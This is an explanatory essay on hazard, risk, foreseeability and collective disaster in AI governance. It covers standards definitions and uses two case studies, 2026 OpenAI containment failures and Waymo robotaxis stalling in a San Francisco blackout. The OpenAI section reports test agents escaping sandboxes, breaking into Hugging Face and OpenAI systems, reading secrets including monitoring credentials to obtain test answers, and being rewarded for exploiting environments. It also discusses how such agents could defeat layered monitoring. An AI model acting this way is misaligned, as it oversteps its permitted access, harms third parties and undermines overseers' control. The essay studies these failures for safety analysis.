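# Unforeseen events, hazards and risks from AI, and how collective disaster differs from individual risk

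## What hazard, risk and unforeseen event mean

In safety engineering, a hazard is something that could cause harm, and a risk is an estimate of how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. An unforeseen event is one that the people responsible had never listed as a possibility. Engineers and disaster planners have long made these kinds of distinctions for chemical plants, aviation and volcanoes. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) complained that AI literature often uses "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably, although each has its own meaning in the field it came from.

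Confusing hazards, risks and unforeseen events matters because they probably need different remedies. A company can reduce or accept a risk it has measured, but it can do neither with an event that nobody there has thought of. A second confusion is to treat a disaster as one person's risk multiplied by a large population. The multiplication is fine for some purposes, but it ignores whether the injuries happen at once. If one fault injures ten thousand people in an afternoon, hospitals overflow, which they would not do if the same injuries were spread over ten years. AI developers, insurers and legislators now face the question of how far rules made for scattered injuries also suit simultaneous ones.

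### Hazard, harm and risk

Most AI documents build on the definitions in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

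The definition of a hazard doesn't include probability or size. A bottle of bleach is a hazard both in a locked cupboard and on the kitchen floor next to a toddler, but the risk is higher on the floor. ISO/IEC break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the bleach, that means how often the child is in the kitchen, whether the cap comes off, and whether a parent gets there in time. Khlaaf gives an AI example in which the hazard is that a language model produces biased text that hurts some groups more than others. Khlaaf lists the risk separately, with illustrative ratings of "critical" for severity and between one in a thousand and one in ten for likelihood.

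In everyday speech, people don't distinguish between hazard and risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* lists five common technical senses of the word, and one is the cause of an unwanted event, as when people call smoking the biggest health risk in rich countries. Under Guide 51's definition, smoking would be a hazard. The French word *risque* can mean the source of harm as well as the risk, according to Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of one of the two standards bodies.

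AI governance has mostly adopted the engineering sense. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than a hundred experts worked on, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, almost word for word as Guide 51 does. It defines a hazard as an "event or activity" with the potential to cause harm. Guide 51's definition is similar, but it also covers things that can be present without anything happening, such as a tank of chlorine or the file of numbers that makes up a trained model.

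System-safety engineers, who study accidents in which every part may have worked as designed, use "hazard" more narrowly. Thomas's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2013) defines it as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) adds that it must be a state the designers want to prevent. "Aircraft closer together than the minimum separation" is therefore a hazard, but "aircraft in flight" is not, because aircraft are meant to fly. A hazard can occur without a loss, as when a chemical plant releases a toxic cloud and the wind carries it away from the town.

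The two senses classify AI systems differently. In Guide 51's sense, a model that can write working malware is a hazard from the day its training ends. In the system-safety sense, that ability is a by-product of the coding skill the developer wanted, and the hazard is the state in which someone with bad intentions can use it. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses the term in a third way, for events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Guide 51's wider sense is the better default because it counts the model as a hazard before anything has happened, though the narrower system-safety sense is more useful to an operator who has to know what to watch for.

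Some work on advanced AI departs from both by using the size of the outcome to decide what counts as a hazard. This approach appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and AI developers have recently adopted them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reviewed the AI versions and found that they focus on catastrophe. One influential framework, by Clymer and colleagues, sets the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues question this approach using the example of goal misspecification, which means giving a system an objective that only approximates what its developers want. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, whether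 it is a hazard only if the system is also superintelligent and scheming, and who decides.

Defining hazards as only those things that could kill thousands confuses the source of a harm with its size. A team with limited time may sensibly study the largest hazards first, and Feakins and colleagues accept that the narrow definitions exist to focus the analysis, but this doesn't justify leaving smaller hazards out of the definition. For example, a tendency to flatter users, which has so far led a few of them into bad decisions, is left off the hazard list, so nobody is tracking it when a more capable model with the same tendency goes out to far more people.

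### Exposure, vulnerability and the arithmetic of scale

*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) borrows a finer division from research on natural disasters, splitting risk into the hazard, the exposure (the people and things the hazard could reach) and the vulnerability (how easily they could be harmed). There is a risk only when all three are present. For a volcano, the eruption is the hazard, the towns on its slopes are the exposure, and a lack of shelters and evacuation plans is part of the vulnerability.

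Dividing risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability is useful because policy can act on each separately. Banning asbestos removes a hazard. Closing a cracked bridge reduces exposure, though the crack remains, and a spam filter makes users less vulnerable to messages that still arrive. AI systems also differ in which component contributes most to the risk. For a program that checks photographs for skin cancer, it is the hazard, because a single missed cancer can kill. A care robot for elderly people does little damage when it errs, but its users are vulnerable. Recommender systems, which choose the next video or advertisement, seldom do grave damage to any one person, but they reach nearly everybody online. Zanotti and colleagues have such systems in mind when they write that even a minimal hazard can end in disaster when exposure is high.

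A medical chatbot, with invented figures, makes the point concrete. Suppose that each user asks it one serious question a year, that one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, and that one in ten of the people who get a dangerous answer act on it and come to serious harm. That last fraction is the vulnerability, and it would be higher among people who cannot afford to see a doctor. The yearly risk to each user is

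1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000.

With a thousand users, the expected number of serious injuries is 0.01 a year, or one a century, but it rises to a thousand a year if the same chatbot has a hundred million users, even though the risk to each user is unchanged. A hundred million users is a realistic figure, since Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more.

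A small trial would almost certainly have missed the risk, since a thousand users have a 99% chance of getting through the year without a serious injury. By the usual 95% standard, a year without injuries is still compatible with a risk of up to about 3 in 1,000 per user, which would mean up to about 300,000 injuries among a hundred million people. Zanotti and colleagues recommend releasing new systems to a limited number of users first, but concede that some risks appear only at the scale of a whole society.

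Whether a thousand injuries a year amount to a disaster depends on how many happen at once. If the errors are independent, the toll will fall between about 900 and 1,100 nearly every year, scattered over many countries, and each case will look like a private misfortune. A second chatbot might be almost faultless, except that about once in fifty years an update corrupts its advice on drug doses and injures 50,000 people within a week. The average is still a thousand injuries a year, and individual risk, the probability that one particular person comes to harm in a given period, is still 1 in 100,000. But in most years nobody is hurt, and when the bad update comes, emergency wards fill up within days.

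Engineers call what happens in that week a common-cause failure, in which many units fail at once for one shared reason. It can produce a collective disaster, a single event or linked process that harms many people together and strains the means of response. Individual risk is the same for the two chatbots, so it cannot be the only figure that matters. Some regulators of dangerous industrial plants set a separate limit on societal risk, which relates the number of people harmed in one event to how often such events occur. The remark about minimal hazards and disaster therefore needs a qualification, because wide exposure alone yields a large toll, but a disaster in the stricter sense also requires something that links the failures. A hundred million people's reliance on one model is an obvious candidate.

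### Harm to a person, to a group and to a society

Counting injured users may still miss harm to society as a whole. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm by whose interest suffers, using a biased facial recognition system as the example. Individual harm occurs when the system leads to wrongful discrimination against a person of colour. Collective harm is the sum of that harm across all the people of colour who are subject to the system. Societal harm is damage to everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. People of any colour share that interest, whether or not the system ever scans them.

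Collective harm in this sense is a sum that can build up one person at a time over many years, so it is not the same as a collective disaster. Both imaginary chatbots cause collective harm, but only the one with the corrupted update causes a disaster. Smuha also defines harm more broadly than Guide 51 does, including any wrongful setback to an interest, such as the breach of a right. Discrimination that doesn't affect health, property or the environment is therefore a harm under Smuha's definition but not under Guide 51's.

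The distinction matters for governance because much law is enforced only when an injured person complains. Smuha gives reasons why nobody may do so: people often do not know that an AI system wronged them, the wrong may be too small to be worth a lawsuit, or they may have clicked a consent form. Lund, in *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, finds the same gap in current EU rules, which mainly address illegality or clear individual harm and so miss the slow cumulative effects of lawful ranking and nudging. The idea's weakness is that, while an analyst can count poisoned patients, there is no agreed unit for damage to equality or democracy, so the severity part of a risk estimate is guesswork.

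### Risk, uncertainty and the missing outcome

The chatbot's error rate was given in advance, but in practice someone has to measure it, and often nobody can. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" when the probabilities can be measured and "uncertainty" when the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. He wrote that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all" (quoted in Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda*). Knight used this distinction to explain profit. A firm that knows the odds can spread its losses over many ventures and treat them as an ordinary cost, so he argued that lasting profit has to come from bearing uncertainty that nobody can measure.

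Pure risk is rare in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that only textbook devices such as fair dice have fully known probabilities, so treating a real decision as one "under risk" simplifies it. This simplification works well for a machine part with a long and well-documented record of failures, but badly for a new type of part whose failure rate is an expert's guess.

Most AI systems are closer to the new part. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) gives the example of malware. Once a model can write code, anyone can predict that someone will trick it into writing malicious code, but it is unclear how to assign a probability to this before the system's large-scale release. Test scores can hide this uncertainty. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 standardised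 safety tests and found that 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. A model may refuse 98% of a fixed set of harmful requests, but its probability of causing harm among real users depends on what those users ask and what they do with the answers.

An unforeseen event is missing from the list of things that could go wrong. Suppose a medical chatbot identifies pills from users' photographs, a manufacturer changes the colour of its tablets, and the chatbot starts to confuse two strengths of a heart drug. The developers had not considered this when they released the chatbot, but a hospital pharmacist would have thought of it within minutes if asked. So when we call an event unforeseen, we need to say who did not foresee it and when.

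"Unforeseeable" is a much stronger word than "unforeseen". It describes an event that no reasonable inquiry would have listed as a possibility. A developer who says "we did not foresee this" may well be right about their own state of mind, but the claim that nobody could have foreseen it is about the evidence available at the time, which others can check. ISO/IEC use a similar standard for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers any unintended use that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", whether or not the supplier thought of it.

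Nearly any event is foreseeable if you describe it vaguely enough. Someone could easily have predicted that "something will go wrong with the pill feature", but that prediction would have been useless. An event should therefore count as foreseeable only if an inquiry would have turned up a description specific enough to act on. Some cases will be unclear, and people will argue about them after accidents.

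The 210 safety tests that Yu and colleagues reviewed give some idea of how many unforeseen failures could have been foreseen. Of these tests, 170 check for known failures with prepared prompts, and 33 search for new forms of failures that researchers already expect. Five deal with problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom reach safety testing, such as the drop in performance when a model is given data unlike its training data. Two look for behaviour that nobody has anticipated. The shortage of tests for documented problems is less excusable than the shortage for unanticipated behaviour, since it is hard to write a standard test for something no one has imagined.

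The labels also change over time. After the first pill mix-up, such mix-ups are a known hazard, but their probability is unknown. After some years of incident records, it may be possible to estimate their frequency reliably, which would make them a risk in Knight's sense.

### What each one calls for

A measured risk can be compared with a tolerable level, which ISO/IEC base on the current values of society. If the risk is higher, the supplier reduces it, and someone accepts what remains, called the residual risk. British safety law, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company may stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The chatbot's developer might judge whether 1 in 100,000 is tolerable by comparing it with the record of a telephone line staffed by nurses.

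A hazard needs guarding against even when no one can quantify it. ISO/IEC give first priority to designing the hazard out, then to adding guards and protective devices, and last to informing the user. Design comes first because guards break and people skip instructions. For the chatbot, the first step would be to give no dosing advice, the second to add a filter that passes dosing questions to a pharmacist, and the last and weakest to tell users in small print to consult a doctor.

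The terms and responses don't match up exactly, because removing a hazard also protects against events that no one foresaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of flammable materials, which an unexpected chain of events can set alight while they remain in the building, but not once they have been removed. This approach cannot deal with a hazard that nobody has recognised. ISO/IEC acknowledge that limit by defining "safe" as protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, and they would prefer manufacturers to write "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet".

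Planners have to prepare for hazards that remain unrecognised without knowing what will cause them. The *STPA Handbook* takes this approach in its rule that when aircraft come too close, someone must detect the violation and prevent a collision, whatever brought them together. Zanotti and colleagues likewise make continuous monitoring central for AI systems whose uses no one can list beforehand. For the pill feature, that might mean monitoring calls to poison centres, having a way to withdraw the feature within an hour, and keeping an employee on duty with the authority to do so. Keeping the number of users down also limits the damage from any hazard, recognised or not. Some organisations, including insurers, also write scenarios for events that have never happened, which reduces the number of unimagined events but cannot eliminate them.

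Detection and recovery are useful against harm that unfolds more slowly than the response and leaves something to repair. If the corrupted update takes a week to injure 50,000 people, shutting it down in the first hour prevents most of the injuries. If the damage is permanent or complete within minutes, monitoring can only record it, and protection has to come from what the developers removed or isolated beforehand.

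## The 2026 containment failures at OpenAI: hazard, incident or disaster?

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI was still training or testing got past the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. In July they broke into another company's servers. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, one of them reached the internet again and sent questions to an outside chatbot. To classify either event as a hazard, an incident or a disaster, we need definitions that apply to events, such as those the OECD published in 2024.

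### The OECD's five terms

In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) proposed five terms based on a review of more than 30 standards, frameworks and laws. The terms classify events first by whether harm has happened or only could happen, and then by how bad the harm is.

| Term | Has harm happened? | Which harms count |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Yes | Harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment |
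| Serious AI incident | Yes | A death or serious harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure that is serious and irreversible; serious violations of the same rights and laws; serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AI disaster | Yes | A serious incident that also disrupts the life of a community or society and may overwhelm its own means of coping |
| AI hazard | No, but it plausibly could | Any harm that would make an AI incident |
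| Serious AI hazard | No, but it plausibly could | Any harm that would make a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |

These categories are broad. Health includes mental health, and harm to property includes a company's financial losses and damage to its reputation. A system can also cause an incident during development, before anyone outside the company has used it. The infrastructure category is oddly narrower, since a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. A day-long power cut that engineers repair would qualify only if it caused deaths or losses covered by the other categories. Perset and Aranda otherwise leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

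Perset and Aranda's OECD definition of a disaster sets no minimum number of deaths. Whether an event qualifies depends on the community's capacity to cope, an idea they took from the UN's disaster office and the Red Cross. Fifty simultaneous poisonings might be a disaster on an island with one clinic, but not in a large city that could treat all the patients. The harms don't have to be simultaneous either, because small incidents can add up to a serious one and a disaster can last for a long time. Slow, scattered harm could therefore meet the OECD definition if it eventually disrupted a society, even if it never amounted to a collective disaster in the stricter sense.

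The OECD's term "hazard" is wider than the engineering one because it can refer to an event. If a driverless car runs a red light at an empty crossing, the OECD would count the event as a hazard, while a safety engineer using Guide 51 would apply the word to the car or to its tendency to miss red lights. Perset and Aranda explicitly include near misses and also count AI-related risks as hazards, so the term covers sources of harm, close calls and some estimates of probability. The OECD's definition is narrower than Guide 51's in one respect, because the word "plausibly" adds a rough test of likelihood.

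### July: the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems, and had reduced some safeguards so that the models could show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research systems, and then those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) puts the number of cooperating agents at about 1,200. Each agent was a copy of a model working through tasks with software tools, and was supposed to be confined to its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. About 700 joined the attack in an attempt to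 get the answers to the test.

In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained credentials and four private code repositories. Much of this took less than 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

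OpenAI took much longer to respond than the agents took to attack. According to Constantin, an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised a second alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI began a formal security response on 5 July, after part of its research infrastructure became unstable. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), it discovered the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July and then moved to shut it down. The discovery came 23 days after the June alert and at least seven weeks after the internal team first noticed models reaching the internet.

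The July event was an AI incident under the OECD's definitions, because Hugging Face lost private code and control of its servers. Whether it was a serious incident depends on how much harm to property a jurisdiction counts as serious, though full control of a production server is a good reason to call it one. It was not a disaster, because no community stopped functioning and two companies could deal with the damage.

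The same event was arguably also a serious AI hazard. Many developers build on files they download from Hugging Face, and an intruder with the right access could have tampered with them. One break-in would then have caused failures in many products at once. The reported damage includes no such tampering or failures, but the OECD's hazard category covers what could plausibly have followed.

The attack on Hugging Face was the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has found, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, but Kahn reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to the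 Chinese financial news item *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* from 华尔街见闻. The victims were scattered and most of the known harms were modest, but the harms came from one developer's models and testing practices, so a single correction could have prevented many of them.

After the July discovery, OpenAI began its first pause in training, which lasted two weeks from late July. The company announced the pause on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the newest model intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI was responding to the attack, but it was also worried that its next model, Astra, might reach the top level of cyber ability in its own safety framework. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," OpenAI wrote, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after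 autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

### September: a near miss

On 20 September an agent in training, working on a search task, gained limited internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added further barriers. The event had no known victim, but the eleven-day pause was almost as long as the one after the attack on Hugging Face.

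The September event caused no reported harm, so it was a hazard in the OECD's sense and, more exactly, a near miss. It is hard to judge how close it came to serious harm, because the agent's limited access may have ruled out an attack on the scale of July's. The classification is also provisional, because Transluce, an independent AI research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not reply to Kahn about this. If someone lost money or data, an incident also occurred on those days.

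### What was unforeseen?

OpenAI had thought of the general danger. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level of ability, regardless of plans for its release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published two months before the attack, covers both loss of control and cyber offence. The sandboxes are further evidence, because a company builds them only if it thinks a model might act outside its task. Outsiders had expected such an event too. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, described it as "exactly what has been predicted", on several levels.

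OpenAI may not have foreseen the particular route, or that hundreds of agents in separate sandboxes would work together. It may also have assumed that somebody would stop the work if an alarm went off. But after late May, at least one team at OpenAI knew that models were reaching the internet. From then on, not knowing was an excuse only for colleagues who hadn't been told.

A developer might still argue that a heading such as "loss of control" is too vague to act on, because an engineer can't tell from it which of thousands of connections to check. That is a fair complaint about "loss of control", but much less so about "a model under test reaches the internet". A company can disconnect the test, watch for unexpected traffic and decide in advance who may stop the run, all without knowing which connection will fail. The developer might also argue that if every hazard on a company's list creates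 a duty, the company has a reason to keep its list short. That incentive disappears if the standard is what a reasonable inquiry would have listed, since the company then gains nothing by leaving out an obvious hazard.

A better defence is that the warning signs were hard to recognise at the time. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Security staff see many alerts that come to nothing, and stopping work for each one costs money. Suppose, with invented figures, that pausing an evaluation for a day costs $100,000 and a breach costs $20 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than one alert in 200 is the start of a breach. On 27 June the odds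 were probably well above that, because models had already reached the internet a month earlier. If the staff on call did not know this, OpenAI had failed to tell them.

Developers therefore have a duty to prepare for a type of event that has been foreseen. Failing to foresee the particular route it takes excuses, at most, the failure to block that route. The duty also covers earlier causes, such as training. Constantin reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, a form of the goal misspecification that safety researchers already warn about. Jackson and Ford argue that everyone responsible for advanced AI was unprepared, from the companies to Congress. If they are right, common practice in the industry is a poor measure of what a careful developer should have done.

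### Near misses as evidence

As far as anyone has reported, the first sighting in late May was also a near miss. Models had reached the open internet, no harm had yet resulted, and the evaluation continued. A near miss shows that a barrier has failed, but people easily mistake it for reassurance in this way.

The September event supports two readings. Kahn concludes from it that the security measures OpenAI announced in August were insufficient. OpenAI presents it as an example of monitoring that caught a breach. Both are right, because the isolation failed and the detection worked. A simple product shows what each near miss can contribute to an estimate of risk:

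P(severe harm) = P(escape) × P(not stopped in time, given an escape) × P(severe harm, given that nobody stops it in time).

The September escape, which staff stopped before any known harm, is one observation for the first two factors. To turn such observations into probabilities, an analyst would need to know how many training runs passed without an escape and how many escapes went unnoticed. Near misses give almost no information about the third factor, since by definition the harm did not occur. The estimates also go out of date, because a more capable model may find openings that its predecessor missed and do more damage after escaping. Near misses are therefore more useful for identifying which barrier to repair than for estimating the chance of a disaster.

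### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's revised safeguards, which have four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards at each step as the model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think training alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm.

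The most direct change is that frontier training now runs without an internet connection. This reduces exposure, since a misbehaving model can reach fewer outside systems. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, to find gaps before a model in training does. It monitors all research use of frontier models and automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

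A central system can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It works through the shared computing infrastructure, so researchers do not have to build an off switch into each program. But in September, most of the delay came after a person had started checking, and a faster switch would not have made that person decide sooner. The automatic stop is therefore probably the more important improvement. With it, if detection again took 15 minutes, the job would end in about 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours.

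Several layers are much safer than one only if they fail independently. Suppose isolation and monitoring each fail in one attempt out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one attempt out of 10,000, but if a model that breaks the isolation can also disable the monitoring, the figure could be as high as one in 100. This is a realistic problem because the secrets that agents read in July included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI has since put internet blocks in two independent layers, and its halt system is designed to stop frontier research jobs even when the central controls are unavailable.

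Isolation ends, however, when employees start using a model in their daily work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, which OpenAI regards as a major change in the danger. The company then relies more on the model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring. It tests the model before this step, but the tests have to be good enough to justify removing isolation, the most important barrier during research.

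OpenAI has also changed how it handles near misses. It now investigates any safeguard failure, even if it caused no harm, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. This is a clear improvement on May, but the company still decides which of its own failures to make public, apart from any legal duty to report them.

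Outside checks still matter. According to 华尔街见闻, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research said in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run can continue. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

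### What the OECD's monitor counts

The OECD also runs a public monitor that collects records of AI incidents and hazards from news reports. According to the OECD's article *Name it to tame it*, the monitor is meant to show which uses of AI may need regulators' attention and why systems fail. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reports that it had about 2,700 records in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 225 to 383 and then to at least 575.

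The counts don't establish that AI became two and a half times as dangerous. Qiao and colleagues warn that media coverage, reporting biases and changes in how reports are collected all affect the totals, and that software sorts and groups the reports. Calculating a probability also requires a denominator, such as the number of people using AI or the number of tasks it carried out. If use tripled while reports rose by half, the rate per use would have halved. The monitor doesn't measure use, so the risk per task could have risen or fallen.

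Such a record is especially likely to omit near misses inside companies. Journalists could not report the late-May sighting at OpenAI until the company's investigation became public in August, and they learned of the September event from OpenAI's own report. Official channels have so far done little to make up for this. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

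The counts are even less useful for estimating the chance of a disaster, because they do not weight events by the number of people harmed. A faked video that cheats one pensioner and a corrupted chatbot update that injures 50,000 people in a week can each produce a single record. A long run of small, unrelated incidents also provides little information about common-cause failures.

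## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout: many vehicles failing at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Fortune (2025) reported that traffic lights went dark and that driverless taxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, stopped at junctions or in the middle of them. This was a common-cause failure. The cars stopped because they all met the same problem on the same evening and depended on the same group of remote workers for help, not because they had broken down.

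### How the cars came to a stop

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests, which delayed the answers.

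Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities commission. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is impossible with 829 cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. A company spokesman told KQED that staff or tow trucks had to retrieve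 the cars in 62 cases.

Waymo has about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43. That may be enough on a normal day, but a modest rise in demand can turn a short queue into a very long one. To use invented figures, if the operators on duty can answer 40 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits when 35 arrive each minute. If 50 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an operator. This would explain why the service ran well in the afternoon but not in the evening.

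### What it did to emergency services

The fullest account of the effects is the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. Between 2 p.m. and midnight, the city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Waymo cars also obstructed crews responding to two fires, including the one at the substation, and delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

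Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also taking about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

The city might otherwise see forty-two incidents over seven ordinary Saturdays. The power cut made them happen together and also increased the need for clear roads, because people were stuck in lifts and alarms were going off. A shared cause can therefore raise both the number of failures and the harm each one does.

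SFMTA concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the outage, and that the large majority of the extra emergency calls were unrelated to the cars. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the dark traffic signals. It says first responders had to move only two of its cars, but that count looks too low, since the city documented at least four such cases involving driverless cars. In the OECD's terms, this was probably an AI incident because it disrupted emergency and transport services. It was well short of a disaster, since the city coped and its filing attributes no death or injury to the cars.

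### A known hazard and a missed one

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because the designers' assumptions don't fit the situation. It divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The blackout can be placed in these areas as follows.

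| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop and drives on | A car waits at a dark signal for a remote worker's answer |
| Unknown | Conditions that nobody listed but that the car handles anyway | Many cars wait at dark signals together, and requests arrive faster than staff can answer them |

Under the standard, a developer changes the design to reduce known hazards, and searches for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and test driving. Waymo had clearly thought about dark traffic signals. It introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and says they worked well in smaller outages. It apparently hadn't worked out what would happen when a large fleet made these requests during a large outage.

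The filing describes the situation as "a novel challenge". SFMTA replied that "widespread power and communications outages, earthquakes and other disasters will happen", whatever the industry calls them. There had also been a warning during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

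Waymo could have simulated its fleet at several rates of help requests and found the rate at which the queue began to grow without limit. It could have done this even if it had no way to know how often its cars would request help in an outage of this size. By the test in the first section, the overload was therefore unforeseen but foreseeable.

One reason the problem was missed may be that engineers usually write driving scenarios around a single car. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and remote staff treat each car separately.

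### Fixes, and what they left out

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. An alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the company said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but it wouldn't say how many people it had added or commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software.

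Reducing the requests is the most useful of these changes because it makes the cars less dependent on a shared queue. But the change went to the whole fleet, so if the new behaviour is wrong at a certain kind of junction, it is wrong in every car.

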